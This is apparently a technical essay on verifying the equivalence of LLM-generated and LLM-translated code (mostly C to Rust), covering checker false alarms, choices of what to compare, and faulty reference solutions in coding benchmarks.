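A search can run for hours and still be incomplete. In their own evaluation, Bai and Palit ran RustAssure on eight processor cores. Checking each of the four models' translations of the CSV parser (405 lines of C) took about five hours, and checking GPT-4o's translation of the PNG optimiser (3,039 lines of C) took 15 hours. RustAssure executed between 72% and 96% of the instructions in the Rust code, depending on the codebase and the model. It may therefore report that two functions match when some of their instructions were never executed.

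R2C2 took a median of 13 minutes and cost a median of $1.09 per program. These are about half the average time and less than half the average cost, because a few hard programs raise the averages. The most expensive program, which had three nested loops, took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31. Running time correlates most strongly with the length of the compiled code, and also with the number of function calls and loops. When R2C2 found a counterexample instead of a proof, it took 6.6 minutes and cost $0.31 on average.

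The choice of model also affects cost and time. Kim and colleagues tested four models on 21 programs, a third of them hard. On the hard ones, GPT-6.1-Sol averaged $27 and 193 minutes, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $61 and 137 minutes. GPT-6.1-Terra had the lowest price per token but cost more than Sol on every group of programs, and it failed to finish one proof within six hours.

The image library is the only indication of how proof time grows with program size. Its two proofs took 19.6 hours in total for 312 lines, or nearly 4 minutes per line, compared with a little under 2 minutes per line for the short programs. Time per line only about doubled while program length grew more than twentyfold, which is far slower than the exponential growth of path-by-path search. One library is too little evidence for a trend. If the same rate held, 10,000 lines would take about 26 days of computing,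 though proving separate functions in parallel could shorten the wait.

At present, a team could run a bounded check on every sample a model writes, while a proof makes sense mainly for code the team intends to keep. A proof for a short function costs $3 and takes half an hour, which is little compared with the time a programmer would spend reviewing it, so proof is no longer too expensive for programs of this size.

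## Which differences count as a mismatch

A proof that covers every execution can still mislead, because someone has to decide which inputs and results to compare. Comparing too much can cause a check to reject correct code, while comparing too little can let wrong code pass. Some people favour strict comparison because users may depend on any detail of a program's behaviour. Others would ignore differences that no user would notice, since reviewers have to investigate every reported mismatch.

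### Registers and flags

ACCA, the grader for short assembly snippets, is fairly strict because it compares every register, every flag and the stack. In nearly all of the roughly 200 cases where its verdict differed from that of the human graders, it rejected a snippet that they accepted.

One task was to push zero onto the stack. The reference clears EDX first, but the model cleared EAX. Both versions leave a zero on the stack, but they overwrite different registers. Another task was to save the contents of EAX in ESI. The reference uses "mov", which copies the value. The model used "xchg", which swaps the two registers, so EAX ends up with the old contents of ESI.

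Cotroneo and colleagues treat the human verdicts as correct, but ACCA's rejections are reasonable too. The humans judged each snippet against its English description, which doesn't mention what should happen to EAX afterwards. If the next instruction reads EAX, the swap breaks the program but the copy doesn't. Someone with the whole program could work out which registers the later code reads and compare only those. ACCA receives only the snippet, so it compares every register.

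Flags raise the same problem. Both "add EAX, 1" and "inc EAX" increase EAX by one, but only "add" changes the carry flag, which records whether a result was too large for the register. Most programs never read the flag at that point, but a loop that adds very long numbers piece by piece uses it to pass the carry from one piece to the next. If that loop counted its steps with "add" instead of "inc", it would overwrite the carry and give a wrong sum.

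In the few other disagreements, ACCA accepted a snippet that the humans rejected. One description asks for code that takes a counter from the stack into ECX, subtracts one, and jumps to the label l1 if the result is not zero. The two versions are:

```
reference          model

pop ecx            pop ecx
loop l1            dec ecx
                   jmp l1
```

The reference uses "loop", which stops jumping when the counter reaches zero. The model's version uses "dec" and then "jmp", which always jumps, so it might never stop. Cotroneo and colleagues explain that the counter was not zero after the subtraction, so both versions jumped and ended in the same state. The dummy label that ACCA adds for l1 also hides the error, because it leads to the exit and the registers are the same whether or not the program jumps. The match verdict is still puzzling, because "dec" changes several flags that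 "loop" does not, and ACCA should compare flags too.

### Checks that compare too little

ACCA rarely accepts wrong code, but tools that translate C to Rust do so more often. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) tested the published translations of eleven such tools against the original C programs. All eleven had published defective translations, 86 of which had passed the tools' own checks.

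For three of the 86, the check ran an input that exposes the error but compared only part of the result. One system, SACTOR, mistranslated a program that calculates poker odds. The program's test prints a failure message but ends with exit code 0, which normally means success, and SACTOR's check reads only the exit code. Another system, C2SaferRust, translated `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, and its translation loses 4,095 bytes of the test's file. The test sends its output to a device that refuses all data and then checks only the exit status and the error message, so it doesn't detect the missing bytes.

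The third case is RustMap's translation of the compressor bzip2 from C to Rust. It is checked with a round trip through the reference decoder, which is normally a strong test, but a recovery tool for damaged archives repairs the Rust program's output before the C program decompresses it. Every file the Rust program compresses starts with 5,000 zero bytes. The ordinary decompressor rejects these files, but they pass after the repair.

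RustAssure, Bai and Palit's checker, cannot observe callbacks, which are functions that a user supplies for a library to call. The CSV parser libcsv calls one for every field it reads. With one option on, the C version passes a null pointer for an empty field and an empty string for a field containing only quotation marks. GPT-4o's translation passes the same thing for both, so the user's code can no longer distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. RustAssure replaces such calls with stand-ins, so its comparison of single functions could not have detected this. Its records contain no verdict on the function, so the 100% recall Bai and Palit reported for libcsv may not cover it.

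VERT's records list 90 translations as passing the bounded check, but Hassnain examined the published code and found that none of the 90 checks reached the statement that compares the two programs. The code runs the translation on the fixed value 12 and the oracle on 0 or 1. One accepted translation should compute the hexagonal number n(2n − 1) but returns n², which is 9 instead of 15 for n = 3. A working comparison on 0 and 1 would also have missed this error, because the two formulas agree on both values.

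This is a good reason to discount the bounded passes Yang and colleagues reported for VERT. It's unclear whether the fault also affected Kim and colleagues' runs of the tool.

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the published check never compared the programs on an input that exposes the error. The checks therefore missed far more errors because of untested inputs and comparisons that never ran than because of incomplete comparisons. VERT alone accounts for 48 of the 86 translations.

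### Why correct translations failed

The opposite error, rejecting correct code, is easiest to study on the 519 translations that Kim and colleagues gave to VERT, RustAssure and their own tool, R2C2. They traced VERT's 120 false counterexamples and R2C2's 23 to their causes:

| Tool | Cause | False alarms | What would prevent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Inputs outside the domain | 65 | Linking each array to its true length |
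| VERT | Strict equality where the C program has undefined behaviour | 32 | Checking refinement |
| VERT | Preprocessing that changed the program | 23 | Correcting the tool |
| R2C2 | Overflow of a signed integer in the C program | 20 | Detecting undefined behaviour in the C source, or excluding the inputs |
| R2C2 | Access beyond the end of a row in a two-dimensional array | 3 | The same |

Many of the 65 invalid inputs arise because VERT chooses an array's length independently of the array, so the C function reads past the end. R2C2 instead uses one list of numbers to build the C function's pointer and length and the Rust function's corresponding arguments, so the length is always right. A careful user of VERT could probably have prevented many of these false alarms by adding assumptions about the inputs.

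The 32 cases of strict equality follow from VERT's rule that neither program may crash on any input, which leaves no room for refinement.

The 23 preprocessing errors are irrelevant to which differences should count as a mismatch. In some of them, VERT replaced 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones, a change that rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, for example.

RustAssure reported a difference for 68 translations that R2C2 proved correct. Kim and colleagues identify two notable causes but don't report how many cases each one explains. RustAssure sometimes pairs the arguments of the C and Rust functions wrongly, so the two functions start from different symbolic values. It also compares unfinished graphs when symbolic execution times out.

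On the 519 translations, at most one of RustAssure's 74 reported differences was a real error, compared with over 85% of reported mismatches in Bai and Palit's own evaluation. A major reason is that Bai and Palit used models from 2024 or earlier, which made many mistakes, while Kim and colleagues used GPT-6-Sol, which got only three translations wrong. A checker that raised false alarms on 5% of correct programs would report about 26 false mismatches here and at most three real ones. As models improve, a larger share of reported mismatches is false even if the checker stays the same, so it matters more to choose carefully what to compare.

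### False alarms from the proof tool

By the same standard, 23 of R2C2's 26 counterexamples (88%) were false alarms. In each one, compilation had given undefined behaviour a definite meaning, and R2C2 required the Rust program to match that meaning.

In one example, a C function reserves a table with sum + 1 columns. If sum is 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows. In the compiled C program, the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648, and the next instruction treats those 32 bits as unsigned, which gives 2,147,483,648 columns. The compiled Rust program wraps around in the same way but keeps the minus sign when it widens the number to 64 bits, so the size becomes impossibly large and the program stops with an error. This differs from what the compiled C program does, but the C source allows it because the C standard permits any result after such an overflow.

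The three cases with two-dimensional arrays are similar. In an array with three columns, numbered 0 to 2, C does not define what happens when a program reads column 3 of row 0. The compiled program usually reads the next number in memory, which is column 0 of row 1. A Rust program that stores each row separately cannot reproduce this and should not be required to.

This weakness affects R2C2's rejections, not its proofs. When a proof fails, a person who knows the C standard well has to check whether the counterexample involves undefined behaviour. That is manageable with 26 counterexamples in 519 translations.

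A user could avoid the overflow cases by excluding very large numbers from the input domain, but R2C2 doesn't currently support this. It offers a fixed list of restrictions, such as "this integer is positive" or "this string contains only decimal digits", and none of them sets an upper limit. Kim and colleagues expect that support for arbitrary conditions would not be hard to add.

### When memory runs out

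One of R2C2's three genuine counterexamples is the string of more than four billion characters, and the other two occur when the computer runs out of memory. In one of those two, the C function allocates a buffer with `calloc`, which returns a null pointer if there is not enough memory. The function stores the pointer without checking it and returns normally. The Rust version creates the buffer in the usual way, with `vec!`, which stops the program with an error if memory runs out.

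Kim and colleagues concede that many people would call this translation correct, because `vec!` is idiomatic Rust and allocation rarely fails. They could change R2C2's model of the allocation functions so that allocation never fails, and R2C2 should then return proofs instead of the two counterexamples. If the user also excluded strings longer than four gigabytes, none of the 519 translations would be known to be wrong.

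The assumption is sensible for a command-line tool, which could hardly continue without memory. It is riskier for a library inside a server. A C caller that checks for the null pointer can reject one request and keep running, but the Rust version might stop the whole server. The function's code is the same in both settings, so the user has to specify which one applies.

Heimdall, a checker for kernel programs by Dasu and colleagues, assumes that helper functions never fail, so differences in how programs handle those failures don't count as mismatches. The assumption matters for their 115 C programs, which ignore a possible failure in 137 places.

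### Four choices to state

The verdict of any check therefore depends on four choices: the input domain, the observable results, the treatment of errors, and whether the new program must equal the original or only refine it. A function that finds the midpoint of two numbers shows how much they matter:

```
C       int mid(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }

Rust 1  fn mid(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { ((a as i64 + b as i64) / 2) as i32 }
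Rust 2  fn mid(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { (a + b) / 2 }
```

The sum of 2,147,483,647 and 1 does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. On ordinary hardware, the compiled C function wraps around and returns −1,073,741,824. Rust 1 adds the numbers in 64 bits and returns the true midpoint, 1,073,741,824. By default, Rust 2 stops with an error in a debug build and wraps around like the C function in a release build.

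| What the check requires | Rust 1 | Rust 2, debug build | Rust 2, release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result as the compiled C program on all integers | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| The same, but only for numbers from 0 to 1 billion | Match | Match | Match |
| Refinement of the C source on all integers | Match | Match | Match |
| Refinement, but a crash always counts as a mismatch | Match | Mismatch | Match |

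If the function finds the middle position in an array of a few thousand elements, the second row is the right test, and all three versions pass. The first row suits a program whose users depend on the compiled result, as they might with a checksum that relies on wraparound. Refinement is the usual standard for compilers, but it is lenient, because a Rust function that returned 0 for every overflowing pair would also pass, even if real callers supply such pairs.

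Hassnain's study states these choices openly. It compares return values, printed output, exit codes, error messages, written files and the sequence of callbacks. For four of the systems, it allows decimal numbers to differ by up to one part in a million. It excludes differences that occur only where the C program has undefined behaviour or where the input breaks a condition stated in the original's name, comments or documentation. It also retested 88 of the crashes and wrong results after rebuilding the Rust programs in the other build mode, and two of the 88 disappeared.

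Under these rules, Hassnain counts 160 defects, of which 93 are wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs and 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. Many of the 54 concern how programs read numbers. For example, C's `scanf` accepts " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's `parse` rejects it. Someone who considers such input invalid would count far fewer defects, although numbers in files often have leading spaces.

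Hassnain counts a difference only if the C result is the same whether plain `char` is signed or unsigned, which C leaves to each platform. This rule seems to exclude an error that RustAssure found, in which the translated UTF-8 function writes 02 instead of the invalid first byte, C2. The original function stores that byte in a plain `char`, so it writes 194 on some platforms and −62 on others. Under refinement this would still be an error, because the Rust function writes 2 and the original never does.

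Applying written rules still requires judgement. A language model sorted Hassnain's candidate defects, and one of the study's authors then labelled a sample of 12 without seeing the model's answers. Their labels differed on whether two of the 12 should count. One disagreement was about whether the input broke a condition of the original program, and the other was about a difference in how numbers were read.

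## When the reference itself is wrong

A generated program that matches the reference also reproduces its mistakes. Suppose the reference has `n <= 100` where the programmer meant `n <= 99`, and a model writes `n <= 99`. The solver returns n = 100 as a counterexample, as it did earlier, but this time the generated code is right. Changing it to match the reference would introduce the mistake.

Some people conclude that a match with the reference is worth much less than users think, because users want a program that does its job. Others reply that the goal of a migration or refactoring is to copy the original's behaviour.

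### Nine bugs in C programs that served as references

Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in existing eBPF programs while using Heimdall to compare C code with Rust. All nine programs pass the Linux kernel's verifier, which does not check that a program does what its author intended.

| Program | Purpose | Mistake in the C code |
|---|---|---|
| bashreadline | Records commands typed into a shell | Publishes memory that it never initialised, and ignores a failed read |
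| offcputime | Measures how long processes wait | Stores memory that it never initialised |
| filetop | Counts file reads and writes | Copies 4,096 bytes for a file name that is usually much shorter |
| gethostlatency | Times host-name lookups | Copies 80 bytes, however short the name is |
| slabratetop | Counts kernel memory allocations | Copies 32 bytes, however short the name is |
| biostacks and biosnoop | Trace disk requests | Use the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the array (16 bytes), which cuts off command names |
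| BMC | Speeds up a network cache | Returns a code that means "pass" in one kind of network program but "drop" in its own kind |
| Katran | Spreads network traffic over Meta's servers | Has = where the author meant ==, so it overwrites a value instead of comparing it |

The errors in bashreadline and filetop leaked kernel addresses to ordinary software. Linux places its kernel at a random address so that an attacker who finds a memory error does not know which addresses to target, and a leaked address can reveal the kernel's location. The developers acknowledged and fixed eight of the nine bugs. The ninth is in BMC, which has been inactive since 2021.

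A Rust version that reproduced the two leaks exactly could have passed an equivalence check. Heimdall assumes by default that uninitialised memory reads as zero, so it can also accept a version that fixes the leaks by clearing the memory first. The mistakes in biostacks and Katran affect ordinary runs, so a correct Rust version behaves differently even under that assumption.

### Who decides which program is at fault

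A counterexample shows that two programs differ, but not which one is wrong. Heimdall first uses a language model to judge this from the C code, the Rust translation and the counterexample. If the model attributes the error to the translation, Heimdall automatically requests a new one that removes the difference. If the model attributes it to the C program, the translation stops and a developer accepts or rejects that judgment. If the bug is real, the developer has to fix the C program and run the check again to get a verdict of equivalence.

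If the model attributes its own translation mistake to the C program, a developer sees the claim and can reject it. But if it mistakes a bug in the C program for a translation error, no developer reviews the decision, and the repair loop pushes the Rust version towards the buggy behaviour. Heimdall reduces this risk with rules that reject many of the constructs needed to copy these bugs, such as reading a fixed number of bytes from a string.

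Dasu and colleagues tested the procedure on 34 programs, planting one bug in each of 16 and leaving 18 correct. Heimdall reported 13 of the 16 bugs and raised no false alarms. With only 18 correct programs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%. The planted bugs were also of the kinds that Heimdall's rules target, so it would probably find a smaller share of unfamiliar ones.

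One of the three missed bugs was a leak of two kernel addresses. The C program has a 32-byte record, of which only the first 16 bytes are meant to be public. It passes a pointer to the public part but gives the size of the whole record, so it publishes all 32 bytes. The agent's Rust program does the same. Heimdall correctly verified that the programs are equivalent, but the agent had misjudged what the author intended. In the other two cases, the C program confuses the types of stored data, but this doesn't affect any result that Heimdall compares.

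Heimdall has no description of what each program should do. It enforces a few rules that apply to any program of a given kind, such as initialising data before publishing it. If a firewall's author blocked the wrong port, a faithful translation would block the same port and pass.

### Faulty references in coding benchmarks

Wrong references are also a problem in the benchmarks researchers use to grade models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced *HumanEval+*, an early repair that adds many generated inputs to HumanEval's tests. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeAssay* that this work found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems.

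Later audits found more errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) examined a benchmark that pairs correct and faulty versions of short programs, many from HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmark's released code defined the MBPP tests but never called them. One faulty program passed the strengthened MBPP+ tests because the reference for those tests had the same defect. Counterexamples then exposed defects in 79 more programs that had passed the audit.

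Such errors can make an accurate reviewer look inaccurate. Farrag asked six recent models for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Under the original scoring, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. With corrected labels and a cleaner set of programs, they rejected 5.9%, so some of the apparent false alarms were real bugs.

A reference can also be right while the tests built around it are too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were the problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

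- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the reference patch adds but the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests required features missing from the description. One description covers a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three.
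- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Given the audit's findings, some of the 94 patches that Kachroo and colleagues confirmed to behave differently from the reference may be equally good fixes.

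OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In one of these tasks, the reference patch removed ".app" from the end of a program's name. The instructions did not mention this, so agents that reported "Sample.app" instead of "Sample" failed. In another, the tests were so weak that a cache that never stored anything passed.

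Dan and colleagues changed no reference solution, so most of the faults they found were in the tests, instructions and grading software. This doesn't prove that the references are right. Every reference passes its own tests in the final version, but a wrong reference would also pass if its tests contained the same mistake.

Wrong reference answers are more common in scientific code. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists audit a benchmark of research-level computations, where the tests compare a program's results with stored numbers. They found 262 defects in the problems they kept, 192 of which caused correct solutions to fail. The defects included 33 wrong reference answers and 77 cases where the reference followed a convention that the problem left open. For example, one task splits a matrix into two factors. Flipping the signs of both the last column of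 one factor and the last diagonal entry of the other leaves the product unchanged, so both answers are valid, but the tests accepted only one.

After the corrections, the scores of twelve recent models on the benchmark's subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Recognising 150 of the 192 defects that lowered scores required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics, so a programmer who reviewed only the code would probably have missed them.

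A benchmark's average can hide errors in its references. Siddeeq and colleagues audited 138 tasks they had written and found seven references that failed or contradicted their own tests. After repairing the tasks, they regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9%), but 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the pass rate only rose from 91.0% to 91.2%. The errors would have mattered far more to anyone relying on the verdict for a single program.

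References from other sources need checking too. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a large set of synthetic programming tasks with solutions and tests. A human audit of 150 of these tasks found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. Accepted contest solutions can also be wrong. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) identified 589 accepted submissions on the contest site AtCoder with bugs that the official tests missed.

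As models improve, a mismatch is more likely to come from a faulty reference. Suppose 5% of references and 5% of generated programs are wrong, and their errors are independent and never the same. Then the reference is wrong and the generated program is right in about half of the mismatches. If only 1% of the generated programs are wrong, that share rises to 83%. This calculation applies to programs written from a description, but not to translations, where the model copies the reference's errors.

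### What a match leaves out when the reference is right

Functional equivalence compares results and ignores how a program reaches them. These two functions compare a secret 16-byte key with a guess of the same length:

```python
def same_a(secret, guess):
    difference = 0
    for s, g in zip(secret, guess):
        difference |= s ^ g
    return difference == 0

def same_b(secret, guess):
    for s, g in zip(secret, guess):
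        if s != g:
            return False
    return True
```

`same_a` and `same_b` both return True exactly when the guess is right, so they are equivalent. But `same_a` always examines all 16 bytes, while `same_b` stops at the first wrong one, so its running time depends on how many bytes at the start of the guess are correct. An attacker who can measure that time precisely can work out the key one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸. Stopping early is an obvious change for a model asked to make `same_a` faster, and a check that compares only results would approve it.

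Equivalent programs can also use different amounts of memory and time. Heimdall's 109 verified Rust translations averaged 2.9 times the compiled size of the C originals. Dasu and colleagues timed ten of them on a live system. Eight ran between 14% and 89% slower than the C versions, one ran at about the same speed, and one took less than half the time. That last one was faster because the Rust compiler made it clear a record only after a test that most calls fail. Extra running time matters for these programs because the kernel may run them thousands of times a second.

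Checks that run each program alone can also miss concurrency bugs. A translation can match the original in every such run and still lose updates when several processors run it at once, so Heimdall counts atomic instructions separately and Volta looks for data races.

Any program that fully matches the reference also has its security flaws. Siddeeq and colleagues reproduced a security flaw in five of their 138 reference solutions, all written by a person for the benchmark. A generated program without the flaw could fail the comparison if removing the flaw changes the result on an input that the check covers.

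### The case for matching anyway

People who favour matching the reference point out that preserving behaviour is often the stated goal. Dristi and Dwyer define refactoring as restructuring code to improve its quality while keeping its functional behaviour. By this definition, a refactoring that silently fixes a bug has failed. Their originals were benchmark solutions, which did not need to be correct for their purpose. Some of the 933 refactorings they counted as changing behaviour may be bug fixes, since HumanEval and MBPP contain faulty solutions.

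This strictness is practical because other programs may depend on the old behaviour, and a change that mixes a translation with repairs is harder to review. A team can fix the program's bugs before or after translating it. When Dasu and colleagues compared models, they first corrected the C bugs that Heimdall had found with Claude Opus 4.6, then gave the corrected programs to the other models.

Matching is also a good way to find old bugs because it requires no written specification. Translating and verifying the 109 programs cost only $332 in model fees and also exposed eight of the nine bugs. The ninth, in Katran, came from a separate comparison of single functions. KLEE had similarly found errors in BusyBox by comparing it with another implementation.

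This works only if the two programs differ, because an exact copy never produces a counterexample, as the missed leak shows. Translating into Rust helps because some C mistakes can't be copied into it. For example, the Rust compiler rejects a literal copy of Katran's faulty line because an assignment in Rust does not produce a true or false value. But a wrong threshold is as easy to write in Rust as in C, so a translation will usually preserve it.

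Finding that kind of mistake requires information from outside the reference, such as an independently written program or a specification. *Vero* (2026) uses specifications to test whether AI agents can build formally verified software. If an agent cannot prove that a reference implementation meets its specification, it may submit a computer-checked proof that the implementation violates it. The agent can also prove that no program could satisfy the specification, in which case the specification needs correcting.
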